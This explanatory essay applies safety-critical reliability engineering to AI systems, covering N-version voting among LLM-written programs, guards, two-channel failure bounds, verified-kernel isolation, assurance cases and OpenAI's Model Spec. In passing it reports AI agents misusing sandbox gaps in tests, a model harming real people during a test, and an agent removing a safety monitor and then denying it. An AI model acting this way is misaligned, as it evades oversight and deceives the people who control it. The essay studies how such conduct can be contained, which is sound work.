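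AI agents have made N-version programming cheap, since a company no longer has to pay several teams. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the possible gain if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

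Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI agents. Of the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, 27 made no errors on a million inputs, a much higher share than the students' six out of 27. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Switching languages hardly helped, because almost all of these inputs caused failures in Python, Rust and Pascal programs alike. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the first circle is much larger than the second.

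Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful. However, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for individual programs is about 173, so most of the gain comes from outvoting a program that 300 more tests would probably have exposed.

### Guards

Some early users of two-version software needed it only to detect errors. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway signals that turned red when their two programs disagreed, and an Airbus A310 flap controller that disconnected itself when its two programs disagreed. A majority vote can't settle which of two programs is right, but the railway's designers only needed to know that something was wrong, because a train can stop and wait.

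A *guard* is a simple, strongly assured component that checks or limits what a complex one does. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A model that pays invoices has to read thousands of different layouts, and nobody can prove that it always reads them correctly. A guard for its payments can be three lines long:

```
allow = supplier in approved_suppliers
    and 0 < amount <= 100
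    and paid_today + amount <= 1000
```

The last line is necessary because a thousand payments of $90 would each pass the other two checks. If every payment has to go through this guard, an engineer can prove that the model never spends more than $1,000 a day, whatever it has learned. The guard can't detect false invoices, so the company could still lose $1,000 a day to them.

A guard for a moving machine has to act while there is still time to recover. Suppose that a neural network steers a drone around a warehouse and the guard controls the brakes. At speed v, with a reaction delay of d and a deceleration of a, the drone stops within

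vd + v²/(2a).

At 10 meters per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the drone's stopping distance is 12 meters. If the guard brakes whenever an obstacle comes within that distance, the drone will not hit anything stationary, however badly the network steers. When no obstacle is that close, the network can steer freely. The guarantee depends on the brakes and the distance sensor. It is much weaker if another neural network estimates the distance from camera images, because the guard then relies on a learned component.

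### A simple channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to calculate the benefit of a simple second channel. The work began with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they are free of faults, so the regulator's target was a probability of failure on demand of 10^-3. The backup channel is hard-wired and simple enough that it may have no design faults.

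Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. Let q be the probability that the simple channel is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The system's probability of failure on demand is then at most p × q.

The proof uses the fact that a perfect channel handles every demand. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does, so these two conditions are also sufficient for the system to fail.

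Engineers can multiply the two probabilities because perfection is a property of the simple channel's whole design and does not change from one demand to the next. If they know p, learning that the simple channel has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that the complex channel will fail on a given demand. They can't multiply two ordinary failure probabilities this way, because both failures depend on how hard the same demand is.

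With p = 10^-3 and q = 10^-2, the bound is 10^-5. In the example with t = 0.1 on 1% of inputs, two versions each failed with probability 10^-3 and failed together with probability 10^-4. So adding a simple channel that has a 99% chance of being perfect can reduce the risk of failure more than adding a second complex program that works 99.9% of the time.

Both channels may still depend on the same misunderstood requirement or the same broken sensor. Littlewood and Rushby let C be the probability of such a shared problem and assume that it always causes a failure, which gives

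C + (1 − C) × p × q.

They suggest 10^-5 for C, the smallest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for shared causes. The total for the example is then about 2 × 10^-5. Improving p and q to 10^-4 each would reduce their product to 10^-8, but the total would still be just above 10^-5. Beyond a certain point, then, understanding the requirements better helps more than improving the channels.

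Assessors don't know p and q exactly, and doubts about one can raise doubts about the other. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) derives a rule that holds even when the doubts are linked in this way. The assessor multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the two doubts. If she is 95% confident that p is below 10^-4 and 90% confident that q is below 10^-4, her doubts add up to 15%, so she can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10^-8.

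The complex channel could be a neural network, since the proof does not depend on how engineers built it. For an AI agent, however, p should be the failure rate *when the guard has a gap*. A reactor's main channel behaves the same whether or not the backup has a fault, but an agent may behave worse when it finds a gap. Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests measured something close to this rate, and the result for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 3.1%. If a real sandbox had a 1% chance of a similar gap, the bound would be about 3 in 10,000 for tasks of that kind. Even for an agent that misused every gap, the bound would be 1%.

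A second language model can't replace the simple channel, because nobody can credibly claim that it never fails. It may still catch many of the first model's mistakes, but as with any pair of complex programs, its benefit depends on how many errors the two share.

### Warnings that nobody sees and false alarms

A guard is useful only if the rest of the system acts on its decision. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer controlling fuel transfer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate monitor measured the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

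Littlewood and Rushby recommend that guards check what matters for the safety of the whole system, such as the fuel in each tank. Checking a component against its own detailed requirements helps less, because critical software usually meets them and the mistake is often in the requirements.

They suspect that the designers silenced the fuel monitor to avoid false alarms, which are a real drawback of guards. A reactor may need an emergency shutdown once in several years, but a guard that checks it ten times a second makes 315 million checks a year. If each check has a one in 10 million chance of a false alarm, the guard would shut down the plant about 32 times a year, and people tend to switch off a guard that does this.

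The system also needs something safe to do after the guard intervenes. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft can't stop in flight, so another component has to take over. Braking is enough for the warehouse drone only if it can hover.

### Isolation by a verified kernel

The invoice guard offers no protection if the model can reach the bank by another route. A verified kernel such as seL4 can close such routes inside a computer by running the complex software in its own partition, which can communicate only through channels the designers have chosen.

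*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how the US defense research agency DARPA tried this in its HACMS program (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. Engineers then moved its mission computer's software onto seL4 and divided it into partitions. In February 2017 the helicopter flew again, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

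The program's researchers also rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter. Attackers who had its source code spent six weeks trying to take control of it and failed. This is weaker evidence than a proof, since other attackers might have succeeded, but the attempt tested the whole vehicle, including parts that no proof covered.

The camera software did not have to be trustworthy, and the same method would work if a neural network replaced it. But the kernel enforces only the permissions that the designers grant. If they allow a neural network to send steering commands, the kernel will deliver bad commands too, so the steering needs its own guard.

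### Work without a checkable safe region

These guards all depend on a *safe region*, a set of states or actions that a simple program can recognize as acceptable. Aircraft have limits on speed and angle, and reactors have limits on pressure and temperature. Engineers worked out these limits from physics, and a guard can check them with a few sensors.

Advice often has no safe region that a simple guard could check. The same sentence about insulin can help one patient and kill another, so a guard would need the patient's history and enough medical knowledge to use it. That would make the guard about as complex as the model it was supposed to check. Refusing to answer isn't always safe either, for example when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

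Persuasion is even harder to guard against, because the harm can build up over hundreds of messages that are each acceptable. The invoice guard handles a similar problem by adding up the day's payments, but nobody knows how to calculate a similar total for how much a chatbot has manipulated someone.

In open-ended work, a guard can limit an agent's resources and permissions more easily than it can check the agent's results. A company could give a research agent a fixed budget and a computer without internet access, and verify both limits. It could also require a person to approve any action that is hard to undo. The agent then couldn't overspend or contact strangers, but its report could still contain a convincing mistake, and the person who approves the next step may rely on that mistake.

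## Accident records and the problem of specification

A guard enforces only the limits its designers chose, and a proof covers only what is in its specification, so neither protects against a danger that nobody wrote down. Aviation accidents involving software seem to begin with such omissions. Bloomfield and Rushby state that no modern aircraft has had an accident because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves.

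The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A program called MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that the airplane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor was wrong, and the program kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The software did what its designers had specified, but they had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A formal proof that the code met its requirements would probably have succeeded, but it would not have prevented either crash.

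Bloomfield and Rushby cite no source for their claim about accidents and don't say how many accidents it covers. If there were only ten, the true share caused by failed verification could still be as high as 26%. The general pattern is still believable, because the chemical reactor that overheated with its catalyst valve open and the Airbus that starved two of its engines of fuel had similar causes.

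The record also doesn't mean that verification is unimportant. Aircraft makers rarely verify their software with formal proofs, relying instead on code reviews, automated code analysis and extensive testing. Bloomfield and Rushby call these methods elementary, slow and expensive. The methods work because engineers understand the code, and they don't have that understanding of a neural network.

### Eight steps from environment to assurance case

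Bloomfield and Rushby divide the development of a critical system into eight steps. The table illustrates them with an autopilot.

| Step | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world the system will work in | The airplane, the weather, and how often each sensor fails |
| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve | Keep the altitude within a set range |
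| 3. Hazard analysis | Look for circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose drops without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set limits that deal with the hazards | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements cover every hazard | Ask which requirement covers a faulty sensor |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | Compare two sensors and disengage if they disagree |
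| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | Reviews, tests, proofs or guards |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all of this is enough | The argument that supports a decision to put the airplane into service |

Engineers usually go through the early steps several times, because a remedy can create a new hazard. If they add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they have to consider what happens when that system fails.

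Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for any learned system, because engineers don't know how it will arrive at a particular output. Steps 1 to 5 are also difficult for a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that other companies build into their own products. Its developer doesn't know whether it will end up in a hospital or a toy, and so can't describe the environment or list the hazards. The companies that build the products have to take steps 1 to 5.

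Aviation regulators avoid this problem by judging software only as part of an aircraft. The FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, and it considers a program only for the specific function it performs in a specific airplane. By the same logic, a regulator might certify an invoice-paying system that contains a language model but could not certify the model itself as safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers take a few representative applications through all the steps. Developers and governments have tended to concentrate on worst cases, without explaining how they chose them. Nuclear engineers also plan for worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, but they choose them to bound everything else that could happen. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can easily draw up a list of such cases for AI.

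Bloomfield and Rushby have very low confidence in random testing and red-teaming because there is no theory that leads "from something measured to something useful", for instance from a test with no failures to a claim about next year's users. Their verdict is clearly right by aviation's standards, but it seems too harsh for moderate claims about a narrow task, since a few thousand realistic and reliably graded trials can support such claims.

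### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its authors start with one main claim and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence. For the agent that pays invoices through a guard, the main claim might be that it never spends more than $1,000 a day. The argument could have three parts:

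- Every payment goes through the guard. The evidence is that the bank accepts only payments signed with the guard's key.
- The guard never approves a payment that would take the day's total above $1,000. The evidence is a proof about its code.
- The total that the guard uses is correct. The evidence is a daily comparison with the bank's records.

A reviewer then looks for doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *defeaters*. Suppose the day's total is $900 and the agent submits two payments of $100 at the same time. If two copies of the guard both read the total before either updates it, both payments go through and the total reaches $1,100. The proof is still valid, but it assumed that the guard handles one payment at a time. The authors must either remove the doubt, for example by making payments wait in a queue, or openly accept the risk.

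Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the method, is deliberately strict. The smaller claims must logically imply the larger one, and the people making the argument must be unable to think of any new information that would change their conclusion. They must also ask whether their evidence would fit the opposite claim. For example, a red team might find no harmful behavior because the model is safe or because the team didn't search well.

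The method favors arguments from design over arguments from probability. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its fuel doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is much more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Likewise, showing that an agent has no access to the bank is a stronger argument than showing that it has never misused its access.

AI developers know about assurance cases, but Bloomfield and Rushby found in 2024 that developers often applied them with too little skepticism. The company and government safety frameworks they examined relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming. The usual remedy for a problem was to adjust the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. None of these frameworks covered how to design the surrounding system so that a guard or another component makes up for the model's weaknesses.

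*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete example, a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot must visit four places in a fixed order, stay out of forbidden zones and end its mission if the battery runs low. A simple controller slows it when radiation passes one threshold and stops it at a higher one. The researchers described all this in a formal model and used two *model checkers*, programs that examine every state the model can reach. One checked for correct behavior and the other checked the probabilities of different outcomes.

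Their software turns the second checker's results into part of an assurance case and rewrites the argument whenever the requirements or results change. People still have to link the first checker's results by hand. Automatic rewriting would help with any system whose developers update it often, because an old argument can easily stay in use after the version it describes has been replaced. But the software can only rewrite the argument if there is a check to rerun. The robot's rules can be checked because they are about places, battery charge and radiation readings. The results also apply to the formal model of the robot, so they depend on how well that model matches the real machine.

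### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about far more than a robot's patrol route. In 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has three components:

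- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below a stated limit.

In the small example of the drone with a guard on its brakes, the stopping-distance formula is the world model, "never hit a stationary obstacle" is the specification, and a few lines of algebra are the proof.

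Bloomfield and Rushby regard the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they criticize, but they find only Steps 1, 4 and 7 in it. It doesn't explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or an assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone parts of the process. For example, MCAS on the 737 MAX would pass verification if the world model contained a sensor that is never wrong.

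Andrew Dickson published a longer criticism in 2024. He argued that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols accurately enough for the guarantees these researchers want. Engineers had used formal verification on the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance, but they had not proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

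Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argued that proving a DNA synthesizer can't make anything harmful would require predicting what each sequence does inside a human body. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating a whole body for a year would take about 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were equally simple. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body to start from.

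Social effects may be even harder to specify. A chatbot can mislead people with a true statement or a real photograph taken out of context, and the effect depends on who sees it. Dickson added that even a valid proof would be difficult to use, because a customer can't tell whether the chatbot on a remote server is the one the proof describes.

Omohundro and others answered that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious goal than the one they were proposing. A DNA synthesizer could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety authority, and erase its cryptographic keys if somebody tampers with it. The proof would then cover the signature check and the tamper response, and people would still have to decide which sequences are safe, as biosafety committees already do.

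Omohundro also pointed out that a proof about the future doesn't require a simulation of it. Take a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k. Its energy,

E = mv²/2 + kx²/2,

never changes, where v is its speed and x its distance from the resting point. Since mv²/2 can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. This is an invariant, like those in the seL4 proof. One critic doubted that anything as complex as a brain-sized neural network has such a convenient property. Omohundro agreed that its detailed behavior would be hard to predict, but thought that designers could still impose limits and prove that the system stays within them.

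Omohundro also noted that engineers have exact rules for safe bridges, so a computer could check a proof that an AI's bridge design follows them. Another participant replied that the rules work because human designers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still build in a weakness. Omohundro accepted that current rules wouldn't withstand a powerful opponent, and saw this as a reason to develop stronger ones.

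The same disagreement arose over a real accident in 2024, when a container ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro thought that provable designs could limit the damage from such failures and bound their probability. A critic answered that a proof based on the ship's circuit diagram would miss a blackout, because circuit diagrams don't represent power sources failing. A safe design is also not enough, since managers cut corners, builders make mistakes and crews ignore manuals.

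Dickson has the better argument about outcomes in biology and society, and Omohundro about locks, because a lock has an exact specification and engineers can design it to be easy to verify. In 2024, Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Agents have since written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help with world models and specifications, which are still missing for open-ended work.

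### Can anyone specify open-ended work?

In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called AI safety researchers' wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. A year later he urged them to "sit down and actually write a damn specification", which he imagined as hundreds of pages setting out specific behaviors and acceptable error tolerances for each area of application.

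The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers on such projects know exactly what a device has to do and in what conditions, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They test it under heat, radiation and vibration and compare the measurements with the predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something they left out. Nobody could test the component inside the sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time.

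Most tests of language models only count failures. Jones and colleagues come closer to what Byrnes describes, because they made numerical forecasts of rare behaviors and then checked them. But they got the numbers by extending a curve, not from an understanding of how the model works.

Byrnes doesn't think anyone could write Achiam's specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. In 1994, not even Jeff Bezos could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because such businesses didn't exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had thought of.

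But Byrnes also considers the rest of high-reliability engineering indispensable. People can test AGIs in safe conditions, but the first time many AGIs have a real chance to seize power, they have to behave well without a rehearsal. Only a deep understanding would justify confidence in a situation so different from the tests. He guesses that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions, but he says he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

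Byrnes argues that listing only what the AGI must *not* do, such as break the law, does not solve the specification problem. If the AGI follows the letter of the rules, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, the long list is unnecessary, because "don't do bad things" would work just as well. Nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably follow the spirit of either the list or that single rule.

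This argument is strong for rules that the AI has to interpret and obey by itself, but weaker when something outside the AI enforces an exact rule. The invoice agent might exploit a loophole by making two payments at the same time, but a rule about a daily total has few loopholes, and engineers can close this one without changing the agent's motives.

Some readers of Byrnes's post took a similar middle position. One recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, who described the reactor accident. Her approach is to specify the unwanted outcomes, and then the states in which events beyond the system's control could cause them. If lightning must never strike a device, engineers should design it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm, but they don't have to specify everything else it does.

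Another reader wanted very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of attack. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track, which shows little about driving fast in cold rain. His comparison applies to any measured success rate, but less to a limit that a guard enforces. The $1,000 daily limit holds on unfamiliar tasks too, as long as every payment still must pass through the guard.

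### What a behavioral document can do

The closest thing to Achiam's proposal is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. Most of it consists of direct instructions to the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a few hard rules, such as refusing to help make a bomb, apply whatever a user or developer wants. Most of the other rules are defaults. For example, the model shouldn't normally insult people, but it may if the user asks for a comic roast. For unclear cases, the Model Spec gives lists of considerations and worked examples.

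OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version also drops most of the rules about style and keeps firm limits only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

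Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. He still sees the spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue more.

The new version warns against both literal obedience and private guesses about what people really want. If a user asks the model to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as the user's decision. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how likely the regret must be before the model should say something, which a formal specification would have to define.

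Unlike seL4's specification, the Model Spec contains few definitions that a prover could compare with a system's behavior. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI tells the model to keep its actions proportionate to the objective. No formula can decide whether an action is proportionate, and careful people may disagree. OpenAI reports finding passages where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior".

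The right answer can also depend on facts outside the conversation, such as how the user will use it. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to clarify it. Its main readers are people, who can fill such gaps with common sense.

Even the more exact rules rely on this. One rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless its instructions explicitly say otherwise. This addresses the kind of mistake Anthropic's Mythos 5 made when it attacked real people during a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only *side* effects, since the direct effects must be real too. A human reader will probably guess what OpenAI meant, but a prover would use only the written words.

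Even if the document were perfect, developers would still have to get models to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully do so. Training can lag behind the text, can't cover every situation, and sometimes teaches a model to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Constantin notes that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

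The Model Spec works better as a test oracle. In March OpenAI released a set of test scenarios based on it, and the company wants the rules to be clear enough for one reader to tell whether another's answer breaks them. Disagreement among careful readers limits what such tests can show. If they disagree on 1% of answers, no number of trials can establish that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because there would be ten times as many disputed answers as allowed failures.

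Publication also lets outsiders help validate requirements, and Bloomfield and Rushby trace aircraft accidents to this step. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is help of this kind. He thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in the difficult cases.

Engineers can also turn parts of the document into exact rules for a particular product. "Minimize irreversible actions" is too vague to prove, but "never delete a file that has no backup" is exact, and a guard on the file system can enforce it. The agent could still send an email that nobody can take back, so it needs a separate rule for emails. The engineers have to do a hazard analysis for that product to find out which other rules the agent needs.
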